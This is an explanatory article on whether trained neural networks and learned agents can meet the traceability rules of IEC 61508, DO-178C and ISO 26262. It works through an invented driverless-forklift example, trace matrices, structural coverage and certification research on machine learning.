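# Can Learned Agents Satisfy Functional-Safety Traceability Standards?

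## What is requirements traceability, and what is it for?

Requirements traceability is the practice of recording which parts of the design, code and tests fulfil each of a system's requirements, and which requirement each of those parts traces back to. Engineers use it in many kinds of project, but it matters most where a software fault can injure someone. Three standards cover much of that work: IEC 61508 for industrial equipment, DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Developers following any of them must keep these records and show them to whoever assesses the system.

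Requirements traceability developed around software that people write line by line. A programmer reads a requirement, writes code to meet it and records the connection. Software that learns its behaviour through training has no line of code that a developer could match to a requirement in this way. Whether such software can still satisfy the standards depends a good deal on what it is meant to do.

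### Functional safety

Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and functional safety is the part of it that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. In *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes IEC 61508, gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor that cuts the power before the windings get too hot is functional safety because it has to act at the right moment. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but isn't functional safety, because its protection is passive.

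A safety function is a specific action that a system must perform to keep a hazard's risk tolerable. IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. The safety function, identified through hazard analysis, is to cut power to the motor and brake the blade to a stop within 1 second when the cover rises by 5 mm or more. A separate risk assessment determines how dependable the function has to be, based on how bad the injury could be, from a bruise to the loss of a hand, and how often people lift the cover.

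The risk assessment produces an integrity level, the grade of rigour that the function needs. IEC 61508 has four, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the most demanding, and the blade guard in the example gets SIL 2. ISO 26262 grades functions from ASIL A up to ASIL D. Aviation uses the reverse order, with DAL A the most demanding and DAL E the least. Under IEC 61508, developers must settle the function and its integrity level before they design the system, which assumes that somebody can write down in advance what the system should do.

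This introduction comes from the first edition of IEC 61508. The second edition, published in 2010, is now in force. Voting on the third edition of the standard's general part closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC project listing.

Functional-safety standards rely on evidence of how developers built the software as well as on testing, and trace links are a large part of that evidence. One reason is that software does not wear out. Hardware fails at random, and engineers can estimate how often and fit a spare, but software failures are systematic. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) uses the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure, which is one that follows deterministically from a cause and that only a change to the design, the process or something similar can remove. A second copy of a faulty program therefore fails in the same way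 as the original. Testing helps, but IEC accepts that these systems are usually too complex for anyone to test all their possible behaviour.

### A forklift that has to stop

Take a driverless forklift in a warehouse. Its safety function is to stop at least 0.5 m short of any person standing in its path. The truck travels at 2 m/s. Between the sensor reading that triggers the brake command and the moment the brakes take hold, 0.3 s pass, and the brakes then slow the truck by 1 m/s every second. The distances are:

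- travelled before the brakes take hold: 2 m/s × 0.3 s = 0.6 m
- travelled while braking: v²/2a = 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m
- stopping distance: 0.6 m + 2 m = 2.6 m
- with the 0.5 m margin: 3.1 m

The system must therefore trigger the brake command by the time the person is 3.1 m away. At 2 m/s, a delay of a quarter of a second uses up the whole half-metre margin, and the truck comes to rest touching the person.

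The figures are invented, but the task is standard. ISO's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* covers such automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots; its current edition, ISO (2023), is due for revision. The certification company TÜV Rheinland described the previous edition in a guide for manufacturers, *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021). An older European standard required only that detecting a person generate a signal enabling the brakes to stop the truck. The 2020 edition requires the truck to stop before it touches a stationary person, so an assessor has to examine everything from the sensor to the brakes.

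That edition requires "performance level d" for both detecting people and controlling the brakes. Level d is the second-highest grade on a five-step scale for machinery and corresponds roughly to SIL 2. TÜV Rheinland also points out that the standard doesn't cover people who step sideways into the truck's path. The forklift here has the same limit, since the arithmetic assumes that the person stands still.

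### Trace links and their four jobs

A trace link is a recorded, reviewable connection between two development items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. *Traceability Fundamentals*, a reference chapter by Gotel, Cleland-Huang and colleagues on the field's terms, describes a link as an association between a source item and a target item. The items can be as large as a whole specification or as small as a single function. Traceability is bidirectional when people can follow the links from each requirement to its implementation and tests, and from each of those back to a requirement.

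Developers often keep the links in a table, the traceability matrix. Suppose that the forklift has a laser scanner, which measures the distance to objects in front of it, and braking code that a programmer wrote by hand. Part of an unfinished matrix might look like this:

| Requirement | Design element | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: trigger the brakes when a person in the path is 3.1 m away or nearer | Distance comparison | `check_distance` | T1: dummy in the path, truck at 2 m/s |
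| R2: trigger the brakes if the scanner stops sending data | Scanner watchdog | `watch_scanner` | – |
| R3: never exceed 2 m/s | Speed limiter | – | T2: full power on a straight aisle |
| – | – | `resume_after_10s` | – |

A reviewer looks for the gaps. R3 has a design element and a test but no code, so nobody has built the speed limiter yet. A team follows the links forward from each requirement in this way to show that every requirement has an implementation. For the most demanding classes of software, NASA's traceability rule for its own projects, *SWE-052*, also requires links from software requirements up to the higher-level requirements behind them and to the hazards they bear on.

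Reading the matrix from right to left shows a different fault. The function `resume_after_10s` traces to no requirement. Perhaps a programmer added it so that nobody had to walk across the warehouse each time a truck stopped. But it also lets a truck start moving by itself while a person is still bending down in front of it, and the ISO standard has a clause specifically on avoiding automatic restart. NASA calls an element without a source an "orphan". The project team and the assurance staff must discuss each orphan and, if they decide that the system needs it, add the missing requirement. Backward links let them check that everything built was requested, which they can't do with forward links alone.

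A team can also use the links to find what a change will affect. Suppose the warehouse gets a smoother floor and braking deceleration drops to 0.8 m/s². The braking distance grows from 2 m to 2.5 m, and the trigger distance from 3.1 m to 3.6 m. The links from R1 lead to the distance comparison, `check_distance` and T1, all of which the team must now revise or repeat. The scanner watchdog can stay as it is.

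The trail is much longer in a real vehicle. In a short paper collected in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), Sahar Kokaly of General Motors applied traceability to safety cases, the structured arguments carmakers assemble to show that a vehicle is safe enough. Kokaly's method follows links from a changed part of the design to the parts of the argument that depend on it. Engineers can attach conditions to a link so that, for instance, a change of name alone does not trigger a new review.

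The remaining job is to match tests to requirements. R2 has no test, so nobody knows whether the truck brakes when the scanner stops working. NASA treats an empty cell in the test column as a problem with the set of tests. The backward check also finds tests that verify no requirement. A requirement may need several tests, which may also cover other requirements. A filled cell shows only that a test exists, so a reviewer must still judge whether testing R1 with one dummy in a well-lit aisle is enough.

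Two studies provide some evidence that trace links help programmers, though neither measured accidents. Patrick Mäder, in the collection by Antoniol and colleagues, reported an experiment in which 71 people carried out real programming tasks on two existing projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. A follow-up on 24 open-source projects found a relation between how complete the links were and how many defects a component had. The experiment is stronger evidence, because in the follow-up the more careful teams may have both kept better links and written better code.

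People make trace links during development, and other people review them before the system runs. Under NASA's guidance, a project starts the matrix at the outset and fills it in from left to right, with one column per phase: requirements, design, code, and tests. Reviewers check it at each major project review. NASA's lessons from its Orbital Space Plane project record that contractors' matrices did not properly cover the reasons for requirements or which part of the system each one was assigned to, and that this hampered the milestone reviews. For the forklift, early review lets an assessor object to `resume_after_10s` before any truck has moved. An operating log comes too late for that, and it covers only what happened while the truck was being logged.

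### Learned agents and their three roles

A learned agent is software that selects actions using behaviour acquired in training. Learned agents range from a single trained network that controls one device to a language model that calls tools (other programs it can operate by issuing commands). Developers shape the behaviour of all of them by choosing data, objectives and a training procedure rather than writing it out as instructions.

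Such an agent can relate to a safety function in three ways. It can perform the function itself, run equipment that a conventional safety function guards, or serve as a tool that helps people build conventional safety software. The scope of the ISO/IEC report lists the same three uses. Whether a learned agent can meet the traceability demands depends on its role, because the links from the stopping requirement end in a different place for each one.

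In one version of the forklift, the agent is a learned person detector. A camera feeds a neural network trained on images of people in warehouses, and the network's output triggers the brakes. Deciding whether to brake is the safety function. IEC counts everything the function needs as part of the safety-related system, from the sensor through the control logic to the brake, so the network has to meet the function's full integrity level. The trace from R1 now leads to a set of trained weights. Markus Borg and two colleagues raised this difficulty for cars in the collection by Antoniol and colleagues. They asked whether, when a network makes a car stop for pedestrians, the trace links should point to parts of the network or to the training images.

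In another version, a language model dispatches the trucks. It reads the orders, assigns a truck to each pallet, and sends the trucks their routes and speeds. Each truck also carries the laser scanner and the hand-written code from the matrix above, which apply the brakes at 3.1 m whatever the dispatcher has commanded, so the truck stops even if it was sent straight at somebody.

This holds only as long as the dispatcher cannot interfere with the safeguard or the assumptions behind it. If it could command a speed of 3 m/s, the truck would need 5.4 m to stop, and a scanner set to 3.1 m would react far too late. The speed limit in R3 therefore has to be enforced in the conventional part as well. Industry is already building similar arrangements. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute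 designed for Hitachi, intended to let AI-based controllers run industrial robots safely.

In the last version, an agent writes `check_distance` from R1, engineers review and test the code, and the truck runs it with no learned agent on board. Every line can be linked to a requirement because the product is ordinary code. The remaining questions are whether the agent's code is right, whether the links are right if the agent wrote those too, and who checked them.

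The same language model may both dispatch trucks and patch their braking code, in which case it needs evidence for both jobs. The scanner offers no protection against a bad patch to the code that reads its data.

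## What do IEC 61508, DO-178C and ISO 26262 actually require?

This section starts with DO-178C because it sets out the chain of traceability links in the most detail, although it is an aviation standard and does not apply to forklifts. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require much the same links but organise them differently. All three let developers use other methods if they can justify them, and any case for a learned agent has to rely on that permission.

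### DO-178C: from system requirements to test results

DO-178C distinguishes objectives, which a developer must meet, from activities, which are ways of meeting them. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) checked which of the objectives a neural network could meet. Their tables are also a useful guide to what the standard requires of ordinary software.

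The chain starts with the system requirements that the aircraft's engineers assign to the software. Software developers refine these into high-level requirements, which set out what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) quotes DO-178C's definition of low-level requirements as those "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". A programmer writes the source code from these low-level requirements, a compiler turns it into executable object code (the file that runs on the aircraft), and testers run that file to check whether it meets the requirements.

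In the forklift, R1 is the high-level requirement to trigger the brakes when a person in the path is 3.1 m away or nearer. A programmer can't write code from R1 alone because it doesn't specify which of the scanner's beams cover the path or how the software should recognise a person. The low-level requirement, which specifies both, is to command the brakes when any beam aimed at the path measures 3,100 mm or less. This treats every object as a person, which is crude but safe.

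Developers can only write requirements this concrete once they have divided the software into parts. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that developers therefore refine requirements and choose an architecture together. When the forklift's engineers choose a distance comparison and a separate watchdog for the scanner, they write low-level requirements for each part. DO-178C doesn't require a link from the architecture back to the high-level requirements, because the architecture is a design decision.

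Section 5.5 of the standard covers the links that developers make while they build the software, and section 6.5 covers the links to tests. The standard treats the links as a deliverable in its own right, called trace data. A consultancy's review form, the *Software Traceability Matrix Review Checklist* (2023), divides them into six pairs, each of which a reviewer must be able to follow in both directions:

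- system requirements and high-level requirements
- high-level and low-level requirements
- low-level requirements and source code
- software requirements and test cases
- test cases and test procedures
- test procedures and test results

Without the links in the last two pairs, nobody can be sure that a "pass" in the results file belongs to the test that the requirement needed. A test case specifies only the inputs and the expected outcome, while the procedure describes how to run it.

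Aravantinos and Diehl describe a typical link from code to a requirement as a comment above a function that gives the requirement's number. An engineer usually types the number in by hand. They see the link as a pragmatic substitute for a proper justification of the code, and think its main benefit is that somebody has to consider whether the code is justified.

DO-178C also doesn't fix the order of the work. A team can write some code, go back to the requirements and change both, as long as the final set of documents is coherent. In principle it could even add all the traceability links at the end, though Aravantinos and Diehl don't recommend it. So developing neural networks by trial and error doesn't break the rules by itself, and the difficulty is in what engineers can deliver at the end.

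### The forklift's trace table

The table below completes the forklift's matrix and adds the extra detail that DO-178C calls for. The team has built the speed limiter and written the missing test of the scanner watchdog. It has also removed `resume_after_10s` and written a requirement for the opposite behaviour. Both the forklift and the results are invented.

| Hazard | High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | Code | Test and result |
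|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: truck hits a person standing in its path | R1: trigger the brakes when a person in the path is 3.1 m away or nearer | Command the brakes when any beam aimed at the path reports 3,100 mm or less | `check_distance` | T1: dummy in the path, truck at 2 m/s. Stopped 0.52 m short: pass |
| H1 | R2: trigger the brakes if the scanner stops sending data | Command the brakes when the newest reading is more than 100 ms old | `watch_scanner` | T3: scanner unplugged on the move. Brakes applied: pass |
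| H1 | R3: never exceed 2 m/s | Cut drive power when the wheel sensor reads 1.9 m/s or more | `limit_speed` | T2: full power on a straight aisle. Peak 1.97 m/s: pass |
| H2: truck moves off while a person is in front of it | R4: after a safety stop, stay still until an operator resets the truck | Hold the brakes on until the reset input changes from 0 to 1 | `hold_stop` | T4: no reset for ten minutes. Truck stayed still: pass |
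| – | D1: keep the brakes on after power-up until the scanner is ready | Hold the brakes on until the scanner reports a completed self-test | `wait_for_scanner` | T5: drive command during start-up. Truck stayed still: pass |

D1 has no hazard beside it because it arose from the engineers' choice of a scanner that takes a few seconds to start, not from the analysis of the warehouse. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, one that comes from a design decision instead of a requirement further up. Derived requirements are legitimate, but Dmitriev and colleagues list an objective, at both the high and the low level, that developers must define them and give them to the people responsible for the system, including those assessing its safety.

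Suppose dust in the warehouse keeps stopping the truck, and a programmer decides to ignore any object that appears in only one scan. The scanner makes 20 scans a second, so waiting for another scan takes 0.05 s. At 2 m/s, the truck travels another 0.1 m in that time and stops 0.4 m from the person instead of the 0.5 m that the safety function requires. The programmer may not know about the half-metre margin, but the safety assessors do, and they can either reject the filter or increase the trigger distance.

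### Structural coverage as a check for unrequested code

People write trace links and can get them wrong. If somebody had typed "R1" above `resume_after_10s`, the matrix would have looked complete. DO-178C therefore has a second check, called structural coverage, that doesn't depend on the links. Testers run the tests they wrote from the requirements and measure which parts of the source code those tests exercised.

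If T1 ended when the truck came to rest, `resume_after_10s` never ran, and the coverage report lists its lines as unexecuted regardless of the comment above them. The team then has to find out why. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that code no test has reached can indicate a gap in the tests or requirements, or a function nobody intended.

The standard has three measures of coverage, and a single line of braking code is enough to tell them apart. Suppose that the truck brakes if `distance <= 3100 or data_age > 100`, with the distance in millimetres and the age of the data in milliseconds:

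- Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. One test with a person at 3 m does that, since the condition is true and the brake command runs.
- Decision coverage requires each decision to come out both true and false. The team has to add a test with an empty aisle and a working scanner.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each part of the condition can change the outcome by itself. The team has to add a test with an empty aisle and a silent scanner.

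DO-178C requires statement coverage for Level C software, adds decision coverage at Level B, and adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at Level A. For example, if a single decision in a truck's software applies the brakes when a person is detected or the scanner fails, only MC/DC requires a test showing that a scanner failure alone applies the brakes.

Coverage has limits even for ordinary code. It only measures existing code, so it won't reveal a function that somebody forgot to write, although the forward links will. A line that ran during a test may also still be wrong.

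### What is left at Level D

In DO-178C, Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The number of objectives falls from Level A to Level E, and at Levels A and B someone other than the author must do some of the checks.

Traceability requirements drop most between Levels C and D. A Level D developer must still write high-level requirements, pass any derived ones to the system engineers, define an architecture and produce the executable. But Dmitriev and colleagues show that the objectives on low-level requirements and source code no longer apply. Structural coverage is not required either. By their analysis, nine of DO-178C's 43 verification objectives remain at Level D. The developer must show, among other things, that the high-level requirements trace to the system requirements, that tests cover them, and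 that the executable meets them and handles abnormal inputs.

A Level D team could leave the columns for low-level requirements and code blank in the forklift's table, because an assessor would check only that each high-level requirement had a source and a test.

Dmitriev and colleagues used this gap to argue that a neural network that doesn't keep learning in flight could meet every applicable objective at Level D. They proposed that engineers train the network before the software process starts and hand it over as a model that replaces the low-level requirements. Nobody can trace the network's weights to individual functions, but Level D doesn't require this.

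The argument seems sound within its limits, and it needs no change to the standard. But Level D is for failures with minor consequences, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, and a forklift hitting someone is more serious than that. The exemption therefore covers only the functions for which a missing link would do the least harm.

### IEC 61508-3: traceability as a technique

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software. In the 2010 edition, clause 7 sets out the development phases, and Annex A, which is binding, gives guidance on choosing techniques for each phase. IEC (2010) grades these techniques, which include traceability, against "systematic capability", which is how well a component's development protects it against systematic failures.

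Part 7 of IEC 61508 explains the purpose of each technique. Its text on traceability, reproduced in a lecture in the University of Edinburgh's *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024), lists nine places where forward links are useful. These links run from the system's safety requirements to the software's safety requirements, from there to the architecture and design, and on to the plans for testing, validation and later modification.

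Seven items on the list are backward links, which must show that a requirement justifies each implementation decision. For the forklift, these links lead from `check_distance` to the design of the distance comparison, then to the architecture, then to R1. They go one step further than DO-178C's trace data by linking the safety requirements to the "perceived safety needs" behind them, which here means the people walking in the warehouse.

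Source code appears only once in the two lists, where it links back to the detailed design. The other links connect documents and plans that a team would also have to write for a learned component. The text also uses "implementation" to mean more than code. On a natural reading, choosing a set of training images is also an implementation decision that some requirement has to justify.

Assessors turn this into concrete checks. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, publishes a template for assessing software against Part 3. The entry on traceability applies at every SIL and requires evidence that:

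- each software safety requirement has a unique identifier
- each one traces to the relevant system requirements
- any requirement that the team changed or added after fixing a version of the specification traces to a change request

Under the same entry, assessors should look for signs that a team had trouble writing a requirement down, such as disagreements over it or many rewrites of the same passage. This seems a good test for a requirement like "detect a person", which is easy to agree on in general but harder to agree on when the person is on a ladder or behind a pallet.

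Under the template, assessors can take a representative sample of the software requirements, rather than check every link, and verify that each came from a system requirement. Its advice for SIL 4 is to pick requirements that are difficult or that have often caused problems, such as those on timing. The demands on the requirements also increase with the SIL. At SIL 3, a complete set of traceable checks must be able to cover them, and at SIL 4 the team must specify the safety function in a formal, mathematical notation.

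Traceability also applies between versions. The team must keep its code, test plans, results and development tools under version control and be able to rebuild earlier versions. This should be fairly easy for learned components. Dmitriev and colleagues judged the corresponding DO-178C objectives achievable for machine learning at any level, though they cautioned about the size of the datasets.

Annex C of IEC 61508 Part 3 gives informal guidance on how convincing the evidence should be at each SIL. This guidance appears in The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide to the template, in which each entry is called a target of evaluation (TOE). For SIL 1 and 2, the evidence may have limited or no objective acceptance criteria, as with tests that an experienced engineer chose by judgement. For SIL 3, there should be objective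 criteria where possible, such as a measured level of test coverage. For SIL 4, developers should aim for the highest rigour available, which can mean a formal proof. The annex is advisory and includes a warning against applying it mechanically.

### The third edition

IEC has nearly finished replacing the 2010 text. National committees received a draft of the new Part 3 in February 2025, and IEC registered the final text for approval on 1 June 2026. The votes on Part 3 and the general part closed on 13 November, and in mid-November the project listing still showed Part 3 as in development.

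According to IEC's summary of changes, the new edition moves the traceability requirements from the individual phases to a new table in Annex A, which covers management activities that continue throughout the software's life. The new edition also adds requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. IEC has clarified the traceability requirements in Part 2, which covers hardware and systems.

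This is a reorganisation, and nothing in the summary suggests that developers will need fewer links. But the 2010 edition attaches the links to phases such as detailed design and coding, which hardly exist for a trained network. A requirement that covers the whole life of the software may be easier to apply to a project whose phases are data collection, training and evaluation. How much easier will depend on which links the new table names.

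### ISO 26262: managing requirements

ISO 26262 addresses traceability in Parts 6 and 8. Part 6 covers software development and grades its methods by ASIL. Clause 6 of Part 8, the part on supporting processes, covers how carmakers write and manage safety requirements at every level, from the vehicle down to hardware and software.

Verification Academy's *Intelligent Requirements Traceability for ISO 26262*, a vendor's introduction for chip and system designers, summarises clause 6, which covers the notation for safety requirements, the attributes each must have and how teams manage them. Requirements should be unambiguous, comprehensible, feasible, verifiable and "atomic", meaning that each contains a single demand. "Stop for people and never exceed 2 m/s" would have to become two requirements, because a truck could meet one half and fail the other, and a single traceability link couldn't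 record that.

A carmaker may have thousands of requirements and pass some to suppliers, and the standard recommends software tools for managing them. Verification Academy particularly emphasizes changes. Auditors want to see what changed in a requirement, when, by whom and why, as well as the links from requirements to the work that implements and verifies them. If the warehouse's smoother floor led to a change in R1, the record would have to name the engineer who made the change and give the new braking figure as the reason.

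### How the standards compare

| | DO-178C | IEC 61508-3 (2010) | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules are | Sections 5.5 and 6.5, with trace data as a required item | Phases in clause 7, techniques in Annex A | Part 8, clause 6, and Part 6 for software |
| What the links join | System requirements, two levels of software requirements, source code, tests and results | Safety needs, requirements, architecture, design, code, and plans for testing and modification | Requirements at each level, the work that implements them and its verification |
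| Effect of the integrity level | Links to low-level requirements and code fall away at Level D | Rigour rises with the SIL, but assessors check links to system requirements at every SIL | Methods graded by ASIL |
| Using another method | Explain it in the plans and get the authority's agreement | Show that it meets the standard's intent and satisfy the assessor | Give a rationale that it fulfils the requirement |

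Ordinary software often falls short of these rules too. In *Traceability gap analysis for assessing the conformance of software traceability*, Rempel, Mäder and colleagues (2015) built a tool that derives the required links from a guideline and compares them with a project's links. They tested seven safety-critical systems, and none had links that fully conformed. One explanation is the time traceability takes, which *Traceability Management for Safety Software*, a page from the European research project VALU3S, gives as the method's main drawback.

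A conventional team that is missing a traceability link can add it later, because somebody can read the code. With a trained network, more time and care may not produce the link at all, so the fact that conventional projects miss the standard is a weak reason to exempt learned agents from it.

### Room for other methods

None of the standards limits developers to the methods it lists. The 61508 Association's guide lets a developer use techniques other than those it describes, provided that they "meet the spirit of the IEC 61508 standard". The assessor must check that these techniques suit both the requirement and the SIL. The standard recommends that the assessor be at least an independent person for SIL 1 and a separate organisation for SIL 4, so a developer who wants to replace a technique for a highly critical function has to persuade someone with no stake in the project.

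Similarly, ISO 26262 allows developers to use a method that isn't in its tables if they give a rationale showing that the method fulfils the requirement.

DO-178C allows some flexibility by distinguishing objectives from activities. A developer who finds another way to meet an objective can propose it under the standard's provision for alternative methods, but the objective must still be met. The proposal goes into the plans, which the certification authority sees early in the project. Dmitriev and colleagues would also put the problems specific to machine learning in the plans, under "additional considerations".

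Aviation has already adapted its chain of trace links to new ways of programming. Many engineers now draw a control system as an executable model and generate code from it, without writing low-level requirements in words. DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, lets such a model replace those requirements and lets developers claim credit for running it on test cases. The links remain, and the *Software Traceability Matrix Review Checklist* includes an item on whether links to the model are detailed enough to serve as trace data. Another item covers object-oriented code, where one piece of software can override the behaviour of another.

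Dmitriev and colleagues rely on this precedent when they propose treating a trained network as a model. They acknowledge that the proposal has a weakness. An engineer can point to the block in a conventional control model that compares two distances and name the requirement it serves, but nobody can do that with a network's weights. Running the network on test data doesn't solve the problem, so their argument is incomplete above Level D.

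The developer would have to show by some other means that the forklift's learned person detector meets R1 and contains no equivalent of `resume_after_10s`. The corresponding level for the truck is roughly SIL 2, at which Annex C accepts evidence that relies partly on judgement. At SIL 3 the assessor would also look for objective criteria, such as a detection rate set before testing began.

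## Where does the chain break when behaviour is learned?

The forklift's laser scanner treats every object as a person, so the truck also stops for pallets and loose packaging. Suppose the warehouse's managers replace the scanner with a camera and a neural network trained to find people and estimate their distance. The other software stays conventional, and the team fills in the trace table again:

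| Requirement | Low-level requirement | Code | Test and result | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, detection: find any person in the path and report the distance | None that a programmer could work from | Trained weights, run by a short general-purpose program | T6: 1,000 photographs of people in the path. Found in 994 | **Broken** |
| R1, braking: trigger the brakes when the person is 3.1 m away or nearer | Command the brakes when the network reports a person at 3,100 mm or less | `check_distance` | T1: dummy in the path. Stopped 0.52 m short: pass | Intact |
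| R2: trigger the brakes if the camera stops sending images | Command the brakes when the newest image is more than 100 ms old | `watch_camera` | T3: camera unplugged on the move. Brakes came on: pass | Intact |
| R3: never exceed 2 m/s | Cut drive power at 1.9 m/s | `limit_speed` | T2: peak 1.97 m/s: pass | Intact |
| R4: after a safety stop, stay still until an operator resets the truck | Hold the brakes on until the reset input changes | `hold_stop` | T4: truck stayed still: pass | Intact |
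| D1: keep the brakes on after power-up until the camera and network are ready | Hold the brakes on until both complete a self-test | `wait_for_detector` | T5: truck stayed still: pass | Intact |

Only one row fails, because the team has confined the network to detection. If the network drove the motor and brakes directly, every row would end in weights. The other rows still can't make up for the failed one, because if the network misses a person, `check_distance` has no distance to compare, and `watch_camera` detects only a camera that has stopped sending data.

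Aravantinos and Diehl were among the first to work through this chain item by item, in 2018. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns" written with the European standards body EUROCAE, reviews whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning. It concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. These engineers, from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, still listed requirements, traceability and test coverage as separate obstacles in 2025.

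### Nobody can fully specify a person

The scanner's low-level requirement referred only to distances, so it didn't need the word "person". The camera's requirement does need it, because the point of the change was to tell people from pallets. An engineer might start with "an upright shape with a head and two legs", but that excludes someone kneeling to pick up a box, and a looser definition soon includes a coat on a hook.

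In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), Airbus researchers Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues describe the same problem with runways: neither text nor models can define every way a runway may look in all weather, light and sensor conditions. Developers instead collect millions of images, hoping the data will fill the gaps in the requirement.

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this gap is inherent in the kind of task people use neural networks for. If engineers could break "find a person" into parts concrete enough to code, they could write the program by hand. They tried this for decades in computer vision, and networks did better. If Aravantinos and Diehl are right, a more readable network wouldn't close the gap, because the missing definition was never in the network.

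Learning also changes what a test result means. R1 allows no exceptions, but the network missed 6 of 1,000 people. Aravantinos and Diehl say developers can't expect learned functions to pass every test. The team therefore has to rewrite R1 as a detection rate under stated conditions and justify that rate. An average may also hide a pattern. If all six missed people were kneeling, the truck might miss a kneeling person every time.

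### No weight belongs to a requirement

A neural network computes its answer through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Programmers write only the short program that does this arithmetic, and the same program could run a network trained for a different task. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore describe the weights as memory contents rather than code.

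If somebody deletes `hold_stop`, the truck no longer meets R4 but still obeys the speed limit. A weight doesn't serve a single requirement in this way, because it contributes to the output for many different images and its contribution depends on thousands of other weights.

Software could generate links automatically, for instance by connecting each weight to the training images that influenced it most. Aravantinos and Diehl considered and rejected this. A reviewer who followed such a link would find the weight's value and a set of images, but still wouldn't know what the weight was for.

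Another idea is to treat the weights as configuration data, like a table of settings. DO-178C has rules for such data, but Dmitriev and colleagues point out that the developer would have to verify all the behaviour it produces. That is practical for a small table but, in their view, impossible for a large network.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a set of slides by Cofer (2023), calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" to neural networks because weights don't represent design choices that anyone could trace to a requirement. He seems right that links to weights would be worthless, but the purpose of backward links was to expose functions that nobody had requested, such as `resume_after_10s`. If everyone in the training photographs wore a yellow vest and the network learned to find vests, nothing in the weights would stand out as an orphan. Cofer asks on the same slide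 how developers can show that training introduced no unintended behaviour.

### One photograph covers all the code

Structural coverage doesn't depend on anyone's links, but it fails for neural networks because their code hardly branches. In a common design, the program does the following for each layer of the network:

1. Multiply the inputs by the weights and add up the results.
2. If a sum is negative, replace it with zero.
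3. Pass the sums to the next layer.

A single photograph of an empty aisle runs every line of the code. The code's only decision, whether a sum is negative, will almost certainly come out both ways, because a layer produces thousands of sums. As that decision has only one condition, the photograph then satisfies MC/DC too. The coverage report shows 100% even though the testers haven't yet shown the network a picture of a person.

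Dmitriev and colleagues cite *DeepXplore*, a 2017 study in which one randomly picked input achieved full code coverage. They conclude that developers can meet the coverage objectives for a neural network but learn little about the network by doing so.

Some researchers have proposed measuring how many neurons (the network's individual units) the tests activate, instead of how many lines of code they run. But a reviewer can't read a neuron that never activates to work out what it is for, as a programmer can with a line of code that never runs. Better metrics may not remove this weakness.

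Small networks are an exception because engineers can check every output, which removes the need to know what each weight does. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method that divides the inputs into discrete steps, runs the network on every combination, compares each output with a formally defined correct one and corrects the remaining errors.

Mathematical analysis can also find unrequested behaviour. Cofer's slides describe how analysts used a verification tool called Marabou to examine a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They found that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. A backward link should expose this sort of fault, but the analysts found it without any links.

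These methods don't extend easily to cameras. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that exact proofs become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Testing every possible image is also impractical, since even a small colour image of 128 × 128 pixels contains 49,152 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has about 118,000 digits. Even with faster computers, testing or proving that the network finds people would require somebody to first define the right answer for each image, and nobody has a complete definition of a person.

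### The Level D argument, tested

Dmitriev and colleagues accept that the chain breaks, but argue that this is not a problem at Level D if the trained network counts as the low-level requirements.

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried their approach on an invented but realistic system. A camera on a taxiing aircraft finds airport signs, and the system reads them out to the pilot. They assigned the system Level D because the pilot can still see the signs. They wrote the network's requirements in ordinary words: find signs 10 to 30 pixels high, process an image within 100 ms, and detect more than 95% of the signs.

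The team's final set had 500 simulated images from four airports. They used 55% for training, 15% for adjusting the design and 30% for testing. They also added about 50 real images from videos of taxiing aircraft. They put the test images in folders named after the requirement each group tested, and reviewers checked the folders and the training images against the requirements. The network scored above 99% on the combined test images, and the team concluded that it could meet every Level D objective.

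The case study supports the argument about the rules, but it is a weaker guide to detecting people. The requirements cite a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document that specifies the design of airport signs, and no such document exists for people in a warehouse.

The test score also needs some caution because the test images no longer give an independent final check. When the network did worse on them than expected, the team studied its failures, corrected or added training data, and tested again. This is normal engineering, but Aravantinos and Diehl would save the test set until the developers plan no more changes. Even with 200 fresh images, one sign in each and no misses, the team could be 95% confident only that the miss rate was below about 1.5%. That is enough for the sign reader's requirement, but a forklift with the same result could still miss about one person in 70, which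 would be dangerous.

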